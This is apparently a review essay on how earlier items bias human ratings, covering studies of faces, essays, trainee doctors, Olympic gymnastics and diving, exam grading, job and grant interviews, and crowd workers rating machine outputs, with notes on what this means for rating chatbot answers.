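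Pegors and colleagues found that attractiveness ratings shift towards the rater's previous score and away from the attractiveness of the previous face. The two effects can be separated when the previous score was for how dark the hair was, because that score doesn't depend on how attractive the face was. Attractiveness ratings were higher after a high hair score than after a low one, and lower after an attractive face than after an unattractive one, whatever its hair colour. Showing the previous face for longer strengthened the effect of the face but not that of the score, which the researchers took as a sign that the effect of the face arises in perception.

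The pull toward the previous score could also come from a change in how someone uses the scale, since a rater who temporarily prefers high numbers will give them to both hair and faces. The push away from the previous face is harder to explain this way, because such a preference doesn't depend on how attractive that face was.

A more common method is to put the previous item and the previous rating into one regression. Huang and colleagues did this with 25 female students in China, who each rated 80 men's faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8. On average, their results were:

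rating = constant + 1.09 × current face − 0.23 × previous face + 0.21 × previous rating

All 25 students had a negative coefficient for the previous face's average rating from a separate group, and 24 had a positive coefficient for their own previous rating.

The two influences almost exactly cancel. A previous face that is one point more attractive directly lowers the next rating by 0.23, but it also receives a rating about 1.09 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09 = 0.23. A researcher who measured only the previous face's quality would therefore find a lag coefficient b of about zero, while one who looked only at ratings would find assimilation, with a correlation of about 0.16 between neighbouring ratings, close to what Kramer and colleagues found.

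There is a simpler explanation for these numbers, however. Suppose that no face influences the next rating, but that a student who is a little generous to one face tends to be a little generous to the next. The amount by which the last rating exceeded that face's usual rating would then predict the next rating. The regression would express this difference as a positive coefficient for the previous rating and a negative one for the previous face. With a pull of 0.21, the second coefficient would be about −0.23, which is what Huang and colleagues found. Their regression alone therefore can't show that the previous face had any effect.

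An experiment can avoid this problem by having people view the first item without rating it. In Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, 62 volunteers looked at one face for three seconds and then rated a second face from 0 to 9. The second face's rating fell by 0.14 for each additional point of attractiveness in the first face. This is clear evidence of contrast, although the volunteers may still have judged the first face silently. The effect is slightly larger than the b of −0.1 used in the earlier examples.

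In another task, the same volunteers rated a face after being told on screen to select a random number from 0 to 9, rather than after rating a first face. Each additional point in the number raised the rating by only 0.02, and a Bayesian comparison favoured no effect by about four to one. Entering a number therefore did not clearly pull the next rating towards it. Kramer and Pustelnik suggest that an earlier rating may have this effect only if people chose it themselves or gave it to another face.

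Huang and colleagues tested whether the effects carry over between different kinds of items by alternating faces with ringtones. A ringtone's pleasantness had no measurable effect on the rating of the next face, but the face's rating shifted toward the number people had just given the ringtone. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, mixing very different tasks could reduce contrast without removing the pull toward the previous score.

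In another version of the experiment, people saw each face's average rating right after they scored it. The push from the previous face and the pull from the previous rating were both weaker with this feedback, but neither disappeared. The push was −0.07 standard deviations, compared with −0.11 in the original experiment, and the pull was 0.14, compared with 0.21.

Some experiments find assimilation, in which a rating moves toward the previous item, instead of contrast. In *Sequential effects in preference decision* (Chang, Kim and Cho, 2017), people looked at one photograph, mostly of scenery, without rating it and then rated how much they liked another. They liked the second one more when the first was one that other people liked. Kramer and Pustelnik suspected that viewing time explains why some experiments find assimilation and others find contrast. Several experiments that showed faces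 for a second or less found assimilation, while those that showed them for three seconds or more found contrast.

Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016), in *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception*, are among those who found assimilation with brief displays. It appeared with faces shown for only 56 milliseconds, grew stronger up to 250 milliseconds and then stayed level up to one second. But Chang and colleagues also showed their photographs for three seconds, so viewing time can't be the whole explanation. It may have mattered that their second photographs were all neutral, or that people had to watch for a dot while looking at the first. Reading a chatbot's answer often takes much longer than any of these displays lasted, so the face experiments don't settle whether assimilation or contrast would be stronger when people rate chatbot answers.

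### Essays and trainee doctors

Experiments with essays use material much more like a chatbot's answers. In an experiment by Hales and Tokar, college students scored the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones, and the scores were significantly higher after the poor ones. Hughes and co-authors reached similar conclusions in several experiments with essays of moderate quality, and Daly and Dickson-Markman also found a contrast effect.

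Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) summarise this work in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, giving the direction of the effects but not their size. They point out that most raters were inexperienced and untrained, and scored only a few essays. Their concern is reasonable, because professional markers in real examinations have often shown assimilation rather than contrast.

But experience alone does not seem to prevent contrast. In 2011, Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues ran an online experiment with 41 physicians in England and Wales who were used to assessing trainees. The physicians watched videos of first-year doctors examining patients, scripted to show good, borderline or poor performance (UBC News, *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen*, 2012).

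Twenty of the physicians began with three good performances and the other 21 with three poor ones. Then everyone scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. The average was 2.7 after good performances and 3.4 after poor ones, a contrast effect of about 0.7 points.

The difference mattered even more for the verdicts. After good performances, 55% of the scores given to borderline performances amounted to a fail and 8% to a pass, compared with 24% and 40% after poor ones. A developer who keeps only outputs above a fixed score could face the same problem, because a modest change in the average score can move many borderline outputs across the cutoff.

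Years of practice were unrelated to the scores the physicians gave. Experienced physicians may still have been less prone to contrast than newer ones, because a physician can be no stricter overall and still react less to what came before. The experiment had no group that scored the borderline videos first, so it can't show whether the good performances lowered the scores, the poor ones raised them, or both.

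Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, showed 61 clinicians good, borderline and poor performances in different orders to compare scores with and without an earlier video. The borderline performance scored 3.55 when shown first and 2.96 after a good performance. The good performance scored 4.36 when shown first and 5.01 after a poor performance. Contrast therefore both lowered and raised scores, and it affected a clearly good performance as well as a borderline one.

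The shifts were almost the same size, at 0.59 and 0.65 points. They differ much more in standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3) because the clinicians' scores for the good performance varied less. Comparing only the standardised effects could wrongly suggest that a poor predecessor moves scores twice as far as a good one.

This kind of contrast exaggerates real differences without reversing them. Without an earlier video, the good and borderline performances were 0.81 points apart. When the borderline performance came second, it scored 1.40 points below the good one's unbiased score. The scores would still show which performance was better, but they could mislead someone who compares the borderline score with a pass mark, or with a score from another clinician who saw a different order.

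The clinicians' written comments became more positive or negative in the same way as their scores, although they covered much the same content. Yeates and colleagues concluded that difficulty in turning an impression into a number does not fully explain contrast. The evidence is suggestive, but a clinician who has already given a low score may write a harsher comment to justify it. Either way, written feedback would not necessarily provide an independent check on a rater's scores.

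The scores also suggested that clinicians compared each performance with an average of recent ones, not only with the last. A single earlier video would make up that whole average, which would explain its large effect. If a rater averages the last three items equally, replacing one poor item with a good one changes the average only a third as much as replacing all three. One excellent output in a long, mixed series should then affect the next score much less than the earlier video did in these experiments, though a run of strong outputs could still have a large effect.

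The videos were scripted and clearly different in quality, and no trainee's career depended on the scores. Yeates and colleagues therefore left open how much contrast affects real assessments, where consecutive performances are often closer in quality and an examiner may have to defend a decision to fail someone.

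## Records of sports judging

Olympic judges have years of training, and their scores decide medals, unlike scores in a laboratory experiment. Sports federations publish the scores and the starting order, so researchers can look for sequence effects in thousands of real judgements. They have reported assimilation in gymnastics and contrast in diving. But the way athletes are ordered can produce either pattern even if judges ignore the previous athlete, which weakens both findings.

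### Gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics

In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found assimilation in the gymnastics scores from the Athens Games. Gymnasts tended to score higher after a high-scoring gymnast and lower after a low-scoring one. The previous performance could change a score by up to 0.2 points, according to Slate (2012). That is large in a sport where Jordyn Wieber won a world title by 0.033 points.

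Damisch and colleagues then ran experiments in which students and experienced gymnastics judges saw one performance followed by another. In one experiment, the researchers varied whether the two gymnasts appeared to come from the same country. The second gymnast's score moved toward the first's when they did and away from it when they did not. Prompting participants to look for similarities or differences in a separate task also changed the direction of the shift, as Mussweiler's account of comparison predicts.

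The experiments are stronger evidence than the Olympic scores because the researchers controlled what participants saw and believed. The results suggest that a label can reverse a sequence effect. If the same holds for chatbot answers, raters could show assimilation when told that two consecutive answers come from the same model, and contrast when told that they come from different models.

The starting order in the Olympic data was not random, as Damisch and colleagues acknowledged, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a coach orders the gymnasts from weakest to strongest, their four routines deserve 9.2, 9.4, 9.6 and 9.8, and the judges score every routine correctly. The scores that follow 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 are then 9.4, 9.6 and 9.8. The correlation between one score and the next is 1, which looks like extreme assimilation even though the judges made no errors.

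### Finals with a random starting order

Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, looked for the same effect in scores from the 2009 World Championships. Scores rose as the competition went on, but the previous gymnast's performance made no difference. This doesn't rule out a contrast effect, because the scores came from the qualifying round, where coaches could still influence the order. If they sorted their gymnasts by ability, similar gymnasts would have followed one another, and the resulting false assimilation could have hidden a real contrast effect.

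*Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) avoided this problem by using only apparatus finals, for which organisers draw the starting order by lot. In a random order, a gymnast who deserves 9.8 is as likely to follow one who deserves 9.2 as one who deserves 9.6. The researchers also checked that the draw had worked. Across 180 finals, the average correlation between gymnasts' qualifying rank and starting position was 0.00.

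Their data covered 1,434 routines from 18 European Championships, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2009 and 2017. They studied the execution score, which starts at 10 and falls with each error, and expressed it in standard deviations to combine different apparatus. They estimated how this score varied with the previous gymnast's score, controlling for starting place and home advantage.

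The coefficient for the previous score was −0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to +0.04. Even at the top of that range, a predecessor who scored a full point higher would raise the next score by only 0.04 points. The result was similar for men and women.

Two small, opposing biases remain in this estimate. Lenient panels produce false assimilation, and short finals produce false contrast. These biases could hide a real effect of a few hundredths, but a large effect is unlikely.

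The result also fits poorly with the explanation based on nationality. A country can have at most two gymnasts in a final of eight, so on average at least six of the seven pairs of consecutive gymnasts should come from different countries. If nationality worked as it did in the laboratory, these finals should show contrast. Perhaps judges think less about nationality when nobody draws attention to it, or see elite finalists as similar in other ways.

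Sorting athletes by ability causes a further problem because judges can infer from the order who is expected to do well. In figure skating, the skaters with the best scores in the first round perform last in the second. Courty found in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* that second-round judges relied on those earlier scores, although their instructions forbid it. A developer who always shows the weakest model's outputs first and the strongest model's last would give raters a similar clue.

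### Contrast in synchronized diving

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, tested whether the gymnastics result extended to another sport. The study used all 3,872 judges' scores from the synchronized finals at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Eight pairs competed in each final, with five rounds for women and six for men. Eleven judges scored every dive from 0 to 10. A computer set the diving order at random before the first round.

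Kramer correlated each judge's score for a dive with the same judge's score for the previous dive. With all rounds combined, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.29. But divers perform their easiest dives in the first two rounds and make more mistakes later, so high scores cluster near the start and low scores near the end. This pattern alone would produce positive correlations that look like assimilation.

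Kramer therefore calculated a separate correlation for each judge in each round and averaged them for each event. Most of the averages were now negative, which indicates contrast:

| Event | London 2012 | Rio 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's 10 m platform | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Women's 3 m springboard | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Men's 10 m platform | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Men's 3 m springboard | −0.25 | −0.36 |

Controlling for the difficulty of the current dive changed most of these figures only slightly. The largest change was in the 2016 women's springboard final, where the correlation rose to +0.16. In The Conversation, Kramer described most of the effects as medium-sized.

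Kramer compared each correlation with zero, which makes the contrast effect look larger than it is. A round has only eight dives, and in a series that short, judges who ignored the previous dive would still produce an average correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, for the same reason that subtracting a rater's average creates false contrast. The eight correlations in the table average −0.21, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect would appear even if judges ignored the previous dive. The correlations for the two women's finals in 2016 are above −0.14, which suggests assimilation.

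The remaining third could easily be chance. Kramer calculated the confidence intervals as if every judge and every round were separate evidence, but all eleven judges saw the same dives, and the pairs kept the same order throughout the final, so a weak pair that happened to follow a strong one in the first round did so in every round. If each of the eight events is more cautiously counted as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation is −0.33 to −0.09. This includes −0.14, so the finals are compatible with either a moderate contrast effect or no effect.

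Kramer had predicted assimilation, because gymnastics scores had shown it and because synchronized divers look alike and perform many of the same dives. The result was contrast, and Kramer suggested afterward that judges of synchronized diving look for differences between the two divers in a pair, a habit that may carry over when they compare one pair with the next.

Kramer's explanation is possible, since experiments have changed the direction of the effect by getting people to look for differences. The scoring rules allow a direct test. Only five of the eleven judges score synchronization. The other six each score the execution of one diver, so they have no reason to compare the two divers. If Kramer is right, contrast should be stronger among the five synchronization judges. Kramer combined all eleven judges in the reported results, so this prediction remains untested.

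Kramer also suggested that diving judges look for mistakes and deduct points. Gymnastics judges do this too, so it doesn't explain why the two sports would differ. Nationality might have been a better basis for a prediction, because each pair dived for a different country and the earlier experiments found contrast between gymnasts of different nationalities. A researcher could therefore have used the similarity account to predict either assimilation or contrast, depending on which similarities they emphasised.

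### The advantage of performing late

Athletes who perform late may score higher regardless of who performed before them. This position bias is distinct from the effect of the previous performer, but the two can appear together.

Page and Page (2010), in *Last shall be first*, analyzed 1,522 evaluations from the *Idol* television contests. They found that later singers did better, and that singers did better after a strong contestant than after a weak one, an assimilation effect. However, Slate reported that the producers of *American Idol* put their star performers at the end. Strong singers would then perform late and next to other strong singers, so the order could create both patterns without any bias among viewers.

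Memory may also help late singers when viewers vote at the end of a show, because the last songs are freshest in their minds. Memory can't explain a late-performer advantage in gymnastics, where judges score each routine immediately. Judges may instead hold back their highest scores early on, as Unkelbach and Memmert's calibration account predicts. *Judging the Judges* (2018) describes experiments by Henning Plessner in which gymnasts received better marks when they performed last rather than first.

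In the randomly ordered finals that Joustra and colleagues studied, each later place in the starting order raised a woman's execution score by an average of 0.044 standard deviations, or 0.01 to 0.03 points. For men the increase was only 0.006 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference may arise because women also lose points for poor artistry, which is harder to judge objectively. On the floor, a woman can lose up to two points for artistic faults such as moving out of time with the music.

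On the balance beam at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor of Romania and Aly Raisman of the United States finished with the same total, and Raisman took the bronze medal because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last, six places later. The average advantage of performing six places later on the beam was almost 0.2 points in those years. An average can't show whether the order affected this final, but a much smaller advantage would have been enough to decide the medal.

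Starting order also seems to matter little for men in the most recent data. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, examined 580 appearances in men's apparatus finals from 2013 to 2024. Starting place was not clearly related to final rank on any of the six apparatus. On the pommel horse, the later half of the starters won more medals than the earlier half (23 to 13) and had higher execution scores. But with six apparatus tested at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result by chance is about 26%, so this exception needs confirmation.

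Analysts can also mistake a late-performer advantage for assimilation, because it makes neighbouring scores rise together. In a final of eight, an advantage as large as the women's would add only about 0.01 to the correlation between neighbouring scores. The false correlation could be much larger if raters became steadily more generous over a hundred chatbot answers. Controlling for position, as Rotthoff and Joustra et al. did, largely removes it.

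### What the scores leave out

Even with a random order, the published scores include no independent measure of how good each performance was. *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection?* (Helder, 2023) is a bachelor's thesis on women's gymnastics that partly addressed this by subtracting each finalist's qualifying score from her score in the final, which removes lasting differences in ability. Helder found no influence of the previous gymnast. But the subtraction can't show how well a gymnast performed on the day, and the qualifying score may also contain judging errors.

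The previous athlete may also affect the next performance itself. Helder points out that a gymnast who has just seen a rival fall may become nervous and make mistakes. The low score that follows would look like assimilation, even though the judges scored both routines correctly. Athletes may also take more risks when they know what score they have to beat.

Without a measure of quality, the result can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In a master's thesis, *The Behavior of Judges under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Liu (2021) studied 130 synchronized swimming routines performed in random order at the 2019 World Championships. The coefficient for a judge's previous score was +0.09 in the simplest regression. It fell to −0.16 when Liu gave each judge a separate constant, and rose to +0.51 when Liu also gave each routine one. The same scores could therefore support a claim of contrast (a negative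 coefficient) or assimilation (a positive one).

Liu put more weight on another test, of whether scores tended to fall after a rise. In the simplest version, the coefficients for the previous two changes were −0.60 and −0.29, which Liu took as a sign of the gambler's fallacy. But this pattern appears even in unrelated scores. If a judge gives 8, 9 and 8 to three routines that deserve those scores, a one-point rise is followed by a one-point fall. For a long series of independent scores, the expected coefficients are −0.67 and −0.33, so Liu's figures are no evidence that earlier routines influenced the judges.

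Score records also can't separate the effect of the previous performance from the effect of its score. If the two work in opposite directions, as they seemed to with faces, they could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero, like the one Joustra and colleagues found. An experiment modeled on Kramer and Pustelnik's could separate them by having some judges watch the first routine without scoring it.

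## Records of marking and interviews

Examiners and interviewers, like sports judges, score long series of people who have a lot at stake. Their records are often more useful than sports scores because several raters assess the same person, each after seeing different people, so researchers can check one rater's score against another's. In these records, essay markers have mostly shown assimilation and interviewers have shown contrast.

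### Essays in a university entrance examination

In 2011, 88 raters in a Chinese province spent five days marking short English essays for a university entrance examination. Students had to describe a series of pictures in at least 60 words, for up to 20 points. A computer distributed the scanned essays at random. Two raters scored each essay independently, and a third scored it if their scores differed by four points or more. Zhao and colleagues analysed 146,727 scores of 67,500 essays, or about 1,670 scores per rater.

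They used a *cross-classified model*, which suits data where each essay has several raters and each rater has many essays. The model estimates one adjustment for every essay and another for every rater:

score = constant + 1.79 × share of high scores + other results + essay adjustment + rater adjustment + error

The share of high scores is the fraction of the rater's previous nine scores that were 16 or more. The "other results" are the student's marks for a second essay and for the verbal section of the same test. These results and the essay adjustment help separate the essay's quality from the influence of earlier scores. The rater adjustment removes lasting differences in leniency between raters, which would otherwise look like assimilation.

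The positive coefficient indicates assimilation. Each extra high score among the previous nine raised the next score by only about 0.2 points on the 20-point scale. After nine high scores in a row, a rater would score the next essay 1.79 points higher than after nine lower ones, or 40% of a standard deviation, but such runs were rare. A more typical change, from one high score in the previous nine to four, raised the next score by about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

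The effect varied widely between raters, with individual coefficients ranging from 0.06 to 4.52. Only seven of the 88 were indistinguishable from zero. Assimilation was weaker among raters who had marked more examinations and stronger among those who more often disagreed with a colleague by enough to need a third rater. Zhao and colleagues suggest that examination boards could use sequence effects as a sign of poor marking. However, a rater whose standards change from hour to hour would also disagree with colleagues more often and give neighbouring essays similar scores, even if no score influenced the next.

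The pattern of high scores suggests that something besides assimilation affected the scores. At least four of the previous nine scores were high in 18.6% of cases. If high scores were scattered at random at a rate that produces this figure, all nine would be high in about one case in 180,000. All nine were actually high in about one case in 500. An effect of 0.2 points per high score is much too weak to produce so many long runs, and the raters' average scores differed too little to explain them. Perhaps raters' standards drifted, or similar essays reached the same rater together. Either would make the estimate of assimilation too high.

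### Why markers might differ from experimental raters

An earlier study of a large standardised test also found assimilation. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, Attali (2011) compared each score with the nine before it and found that professional raters' scores for essays shifted towards the scores they had given before. The effect was weaker when more time passed between ratings. Attali suggested that practised raters work almost automatically, which makes assimilation likely.

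The early essay experiments found contrast instead. Most used untrained raters, but training probably doesn't explain the difference. Experienced physicians showed strong contrast in the experiments by Yeates and colleagues. If experience caused assimilation, the most experienced Chinese raters should also have shown the most assimilation, but they showed less.

Monitoring is also unlikely to explain why neighbouring scores are similar. Raters who know that a colleague will score the same essay may avoid scores that stand out, but this caution should pull scores toward the middle of the scale whether the previous score was high or low.

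The number of essays is a more plausible reason. The Chinese raters marked about 330 a day, while raters in the experiments marked only a few. A tired rater may stop comparing essays carefully and repeat recent scores out of habit. Attali's finding about time between ratings fits this explanation, because a rater can recover during a pause.

Comparing performances also takes effort. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis (2014) had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from a speaking test. Successive scores had small but significant correlations, which Davis took as a sign that the teachers were comparing speakers. Yet the teachers told speakers apart less well when asked whether two answers deserved the same score than when they scored each answer separately. Many found it hard to remember the first answer while judging the second.

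The statistical method may matter most. The experimenters varied the quality of the earlier essays, while the examination studies used the scores that raters had given to earlier essays. In the experiments with faces, an attractive face lowered the next rating, but a high rating raised the next one. An analysis that uses only previous scores can therefore show assimilation even if the previous essay itself causes contrast. The Chinese data would allow a better test, because another rater's score could measure the previous essay's quality, but Zhao and colleagues' model does not include this measure.

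But the method can't fully explain the direction of the effect. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2008 doctoral thesis by Ramineni that used a similar method and similar predictors on a US medical licensing examination and found contrast. The direction therefore seems to depend also on what the raters are judging or how they work.

### Shared context and marking order

Neighbouring scores can also be similar because the people being scored have something in common. Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024), in *Hungry Professors?*, studied 14,658 oral exams at the University of Lausanne's law school, where administrators scheduled students in an effectively random order. On a scale from 1 to 6, when the average of a professor's last three grades was one point higher, the next grade was 0.46 points higher.

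Much of this apparently strong assimilation arose because students in the same programme took their exams together. Master's students scored about one grade higher than first-year students, so a high grade often followed other high grades. Controlling for the programme reduced the figure from 0.46 to 0.29, and controlling for the student, professor, course and date reduced it to 0.05. Even 0.05 may be too high, because these controls do not account for a professor being unusually generous on a given day.

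The Lausanne grades also seemed to fall as the day went on, by about 0.005 per student. This decline disappeared once Bergonzoli and colleagues controlled for the programme, because bachelor's students, who had lower grades on average, made up a larger share of the students examined later.

A much larger study, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), did find that markers became harsher. It used data from Canvas, an online system for submitting and grading coursework, at a large public university. Canvas sorts students by surname unless the grader chooses another order. In alphabetical order, students with surnames beginning with A were graded eighth on average, and those with Z fortieth.

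Work that graders reached later received lower scores and more negative comments. Students whose surnames began with U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet scored lower instead, so the names were not the cause. Students also questioned the later grades more often, which suggests that graders became less accurate, not just better at finding mistakes.

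This is a position bias, not a contrast effect, because it depends on the number of earlier assignments, not their quality. Over longer periods the trend can go the other way. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports an experiment in which people rated short stories in random order over two weeks and became more positive as they went on. A steady trend in either direction can be mistaken for assimilation, as can the late-performer advantage in sport.

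### Interviews for a study grant and a consulting firm

Radbruch and Schiprowski provide some of the strongest evidence of contrast outside the laboratory. They studied 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a large consulting firm. For the grant, about 48 first-year university students attended each two-day workshop, where eight interviewers each saw twelve of them. Every student had two interviews and a group discussion, each scored by a different person. At the firm, candidates typically had three interviews in one day.

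The order of candidates was close to random. The grant's organisers gave candidates and interviewers arbitrary numbers, and a fixed schedule determined who interviewed whom. The firm's personnel department set the interview times. Neither organisation had a quota for the workshop or interview day, so accepting one candidate did not take a place from the next.

Radbruch and Schiprowski measured a candidate's quality by averaging the two assessments from other people. They also registered their main analysis of the grant data in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a method that gave a striking result. The table shows their results.

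| | Study grant | Consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a yes vote | 37% | 31% |
| Change if the previous candidate got a yes vote | −5.7 percentage points | −13.1 percentage points |
| Relative to the average chance | About −15% | About −40% |
| Previous candidate's quality, relative to the candidate's own (b/c) | About −0.25 | About −0.45 |

The last row means that at the firm, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous candidate's quality hurt a candidate almost half as much as a one-standard-deviation drop in their own. Applied to these figures, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that about 2.7% of the grant votes and 5.6% of the firm's were reversed.

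The contrast effect also changed who got the grant or the job. Each candidate had two assessments that a previous candidate could influence. For each additional yes vote those two previous candidates received, the candidate's chance of success fell by about a fifth. Combining three independent opinions in a committee therefore did not remove the error.

Better candidates elsewhere in the series also lowered a grant candidate's rating, but the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate.

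Radbruch and Schiprowski still found contrast when they used the interviewer's own previous vote as the measure of quality, as the essay studies did with scores. The difference from essay marking therefore isn't only due to how researchers measured quality. If voting yes makes an interviewer more likely to vote yes again, the contrast with a good previous candidate must have outweighed that effect.

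The Lausanne oral exams resemble interviews but showed no contrast, which makes it harder to explain contrast by the type of task alone. Perhaps law questions have clearer right answers, which leaves less room for comparison. Or contrast with the previous student may have cancelled out a pull toward the previous grade, as nearly happened for faces. Bergonzoli and colleagues used only the professor's own grades for earlier students in this analysis, so it can't separate the two effects. The previous student's grades in other exams could have served as an independent measure of quality.

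### When the previous candidate matters most

The effect of a previous yes vote weakened as the series went on. In the grant interviews, it fell from about 10 percentage points for the second and third candidates to about 3 points for the last three. At the firm, it fell from about 15 points for the second candidate to 9 for the third. This weakening explains much of the difference between the two organisations, because the firm's interviewers usually saw only three candidates a day, and the effect was about as large among the first three grant candidates.

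Experience from earlier workshops or interview days made no difference, and neither did additional interviewer training, age or managerial responsibility. For AI ratings, this suggests that a few practice items at the start of each session might help more than hiring raters who have done the job before. But the interviews don't test this directly, because the early candidates in the series were real, not practice ones.

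Breaks seemed to reduce the effect. In the grant interviews, it was about half as large when at least an hour had passed since the previous interview, and close to zero after a night. At the firm, the last candidate on one interview day had no measurable influence on the evaluation of the first candidate the interviewer saw on the next interview day.

Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the contrast effect was significantly stronger when two neighbouring grant candidates shared more characteristics. The characteristics they counted were gender, migration background, field of study and whether the candidate was the first in their family to attend university.

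The effect of a yes vote for the previous candidate depended on which of the last two candidates was more similar to the current one. If it was the previous candidate, the yes vote lowered the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points. If it was the one before, the drop was only about 2 points. The memory model of Bordalo and colleagues predicts this pattern.

This is the reverse of what Damisch and colleagues found in their gymnastics experiment, where an apparent shared nationality led to assimilation. In an interview, a candidate may be easier to compare with a similar predecessor, which would make their differences more obvious. So a developer can't assume that similar outputs will always pull each other's scores closer.

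### Testing the gambler's fallacy and learning

The gambler's fallacy would also make votes alternate. But it would not easily explain why the effect is stronger between similar candidates, because it is a belief about the next candidate's chances of being good, regardless of how similar the two are.

Another test uses the separate scores that the firm's interviewers gave for cognitive skills, such as mathematics and analysis, and non-cognitive skills, such as leadership and teamwork. If interviewers simply expected a weaker candidate next, strong mathematics in one candidate should have lowered both of the next candidate's scores about equally. If they compared candidates skill by skill, it should have lowered the cognitive score more.

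The results mostly favour comparison. When the previous candidate's cognitive skills were one standard deviation higher, the next candidate's cognitive score fell by 0.096 and their non-cognitive score by 0.035. An equal increase in non-cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's non-cognitive score by 0.065 and their cognitive score by 0.035. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested whether the matching skill affected each score more than the other skill did. The difference was significant only for the cognitive score, so the evidence is weaker than the overall pattern might suggest.

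Interviewers might instead be learning how good a candidate must be to deserve a yes. Suppose an interviewer first thinks an average answer to a case question is good enough, then meets an excellent candidate and raises the standard. The next candidate would be less likely to get a yes. This would not necessarily be a bias, since the interviewer may have been too lenient at first.

Learning explains why the effect weakens along the series, because interviewers learn less from each new candidate. But it doesn't fit two other results well. In a standard model of learning, the order of the earlier candidates doesn't matter, so the most recent should count no more than the first, but it did. Interviewers who had attended several workshops should also have had less to learn, but they reacted just as strongly to the previous candidate.

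Radbruch and Schiprowski also found that the previous candidate had no more influence on the next rating when the other two assessors agreed about that previous candidate. Close agreement suggests that the candidate's quality was easy to see, so an interviewer learning a standard should rely on that candidate more. These tests rule out simple versions of learning and the gambler's fallacy, but not more complicated ones. For example, an interviewer who forgets quickly and keeps separate standards for different kinds of candidate could produce many of the same results.

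### Daily quotas in the minds of MBA interviewers

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, offer a different explanation for a similar pattern. They studied 9,323 interviews at an American business school, conducted by 31 interviewers who saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. From the third interview of the day onward, applicants scored about 0.1 points lower when the average of the earlier scores was one point higher.

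Early scores typically varied by about 0.75 points from day to day, which would change the next score by about 0.075. To offset a drop of that size, an applicant would need about 30 more points on the GMAT, a business school entrance test scored from 200 to 800, or almost two more years of work experience. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews to analyse separately, 17 had a negative coefficient, so the effect was not confined to a few harsh interviewers.

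Because the series were short, the method could have shown a contrast effect where none existed. To check, Simonsohn and Gino shuffled each interviewer's interviews across days 100 times. The average coefficient was −0.002 in the shuffled data and −0.088 in the real order, so the short series can't explain the result.

Simonsohn received the data through Gino, and researchers later questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers. He examined the files and reported no indication of tampering on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint work. The admissions office could not confirm the files because it no longer had access to its old records.

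Simonsohn and Gino attribute the effect to *narrow bracketing*, which means treating a small group of decisions as if it stood alone. An interviewer who expects to recommend about half of all applicants may try to recommend about half each day, even though the school had no such rule. After recommending three applicants in a morning, the interviewer judges the fourth more strictly, even if all four are excellent.

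They argue against contrast because the five scores for specific qualities, such as communication and teamwork, showed no significant effect. They reason that someone comparing applicants should notice differences in these qualities, while someone with a daily quota would care mostly about the overall score. But this evidence is weak because the coefficient for the average of the five scores was −0.051, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.03. That range includes the overall score's coefficient of −0.088, so the effect on specific qualities could have been just as large. At the consulting firm, Radbruch and Schiprowski did find contrast in scores for specific skills.

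The effect also grew during the day. The coefficient was about −0.02 when two interviews remained and −0.10 for the last interview. A quota would produce this growth because the interviewer has fewer chances left to balance the day's scores, but Simonsohn and Gino acknowledge that contrast could produce it too. As the day goes on, the average of earlier scores includes more applicants. An average of four scores measures the day's applicants more reliably than an average of two, so their influence would be easier to detect.

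In the grant and consulting interviews, the previous candidate's influence weakened as the series went on instead. Both findings may hold, because Simonsohn and Gino measured the combined influence of all earlier applicants, while Radbruch and Schiprowski isolated that of the most recent one. An interviewer could aim for a certain number of yes votes and also compare each candidate with the one just before. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that such a target may explain the smaller influence of the other candidates in the series.

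An analyst could use the MBA data to help separate the two explanations by entering the previous applicant's score and the average score of the applicants before that as separate predictors. Under a pure quota, each earlier applicant's score should count equally, whereas contrast with the previous applicant should give that applicant's score extra weight.

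## Studies of people who rate machine outputs

People who rate translations, synthetic voices or chatbot answers also score long series of items. In studies of these raters, the previous item has usually had only a small effect on the next score, and not always in the same direction. The quality of the whole set seems to matter more. When researchers changed which systems were included in a listening test, some systems' scores moved by a full point on a five-point scale.

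### Crowd workers and their previous answer

In 2017, Mathur and colleagues looked for sequence effects in four sets of crowdsourced labels. Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they decided which of two events happened first. Workers were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it, even after the researchers controlled for the experts' answer and the worker's general preference for one label.

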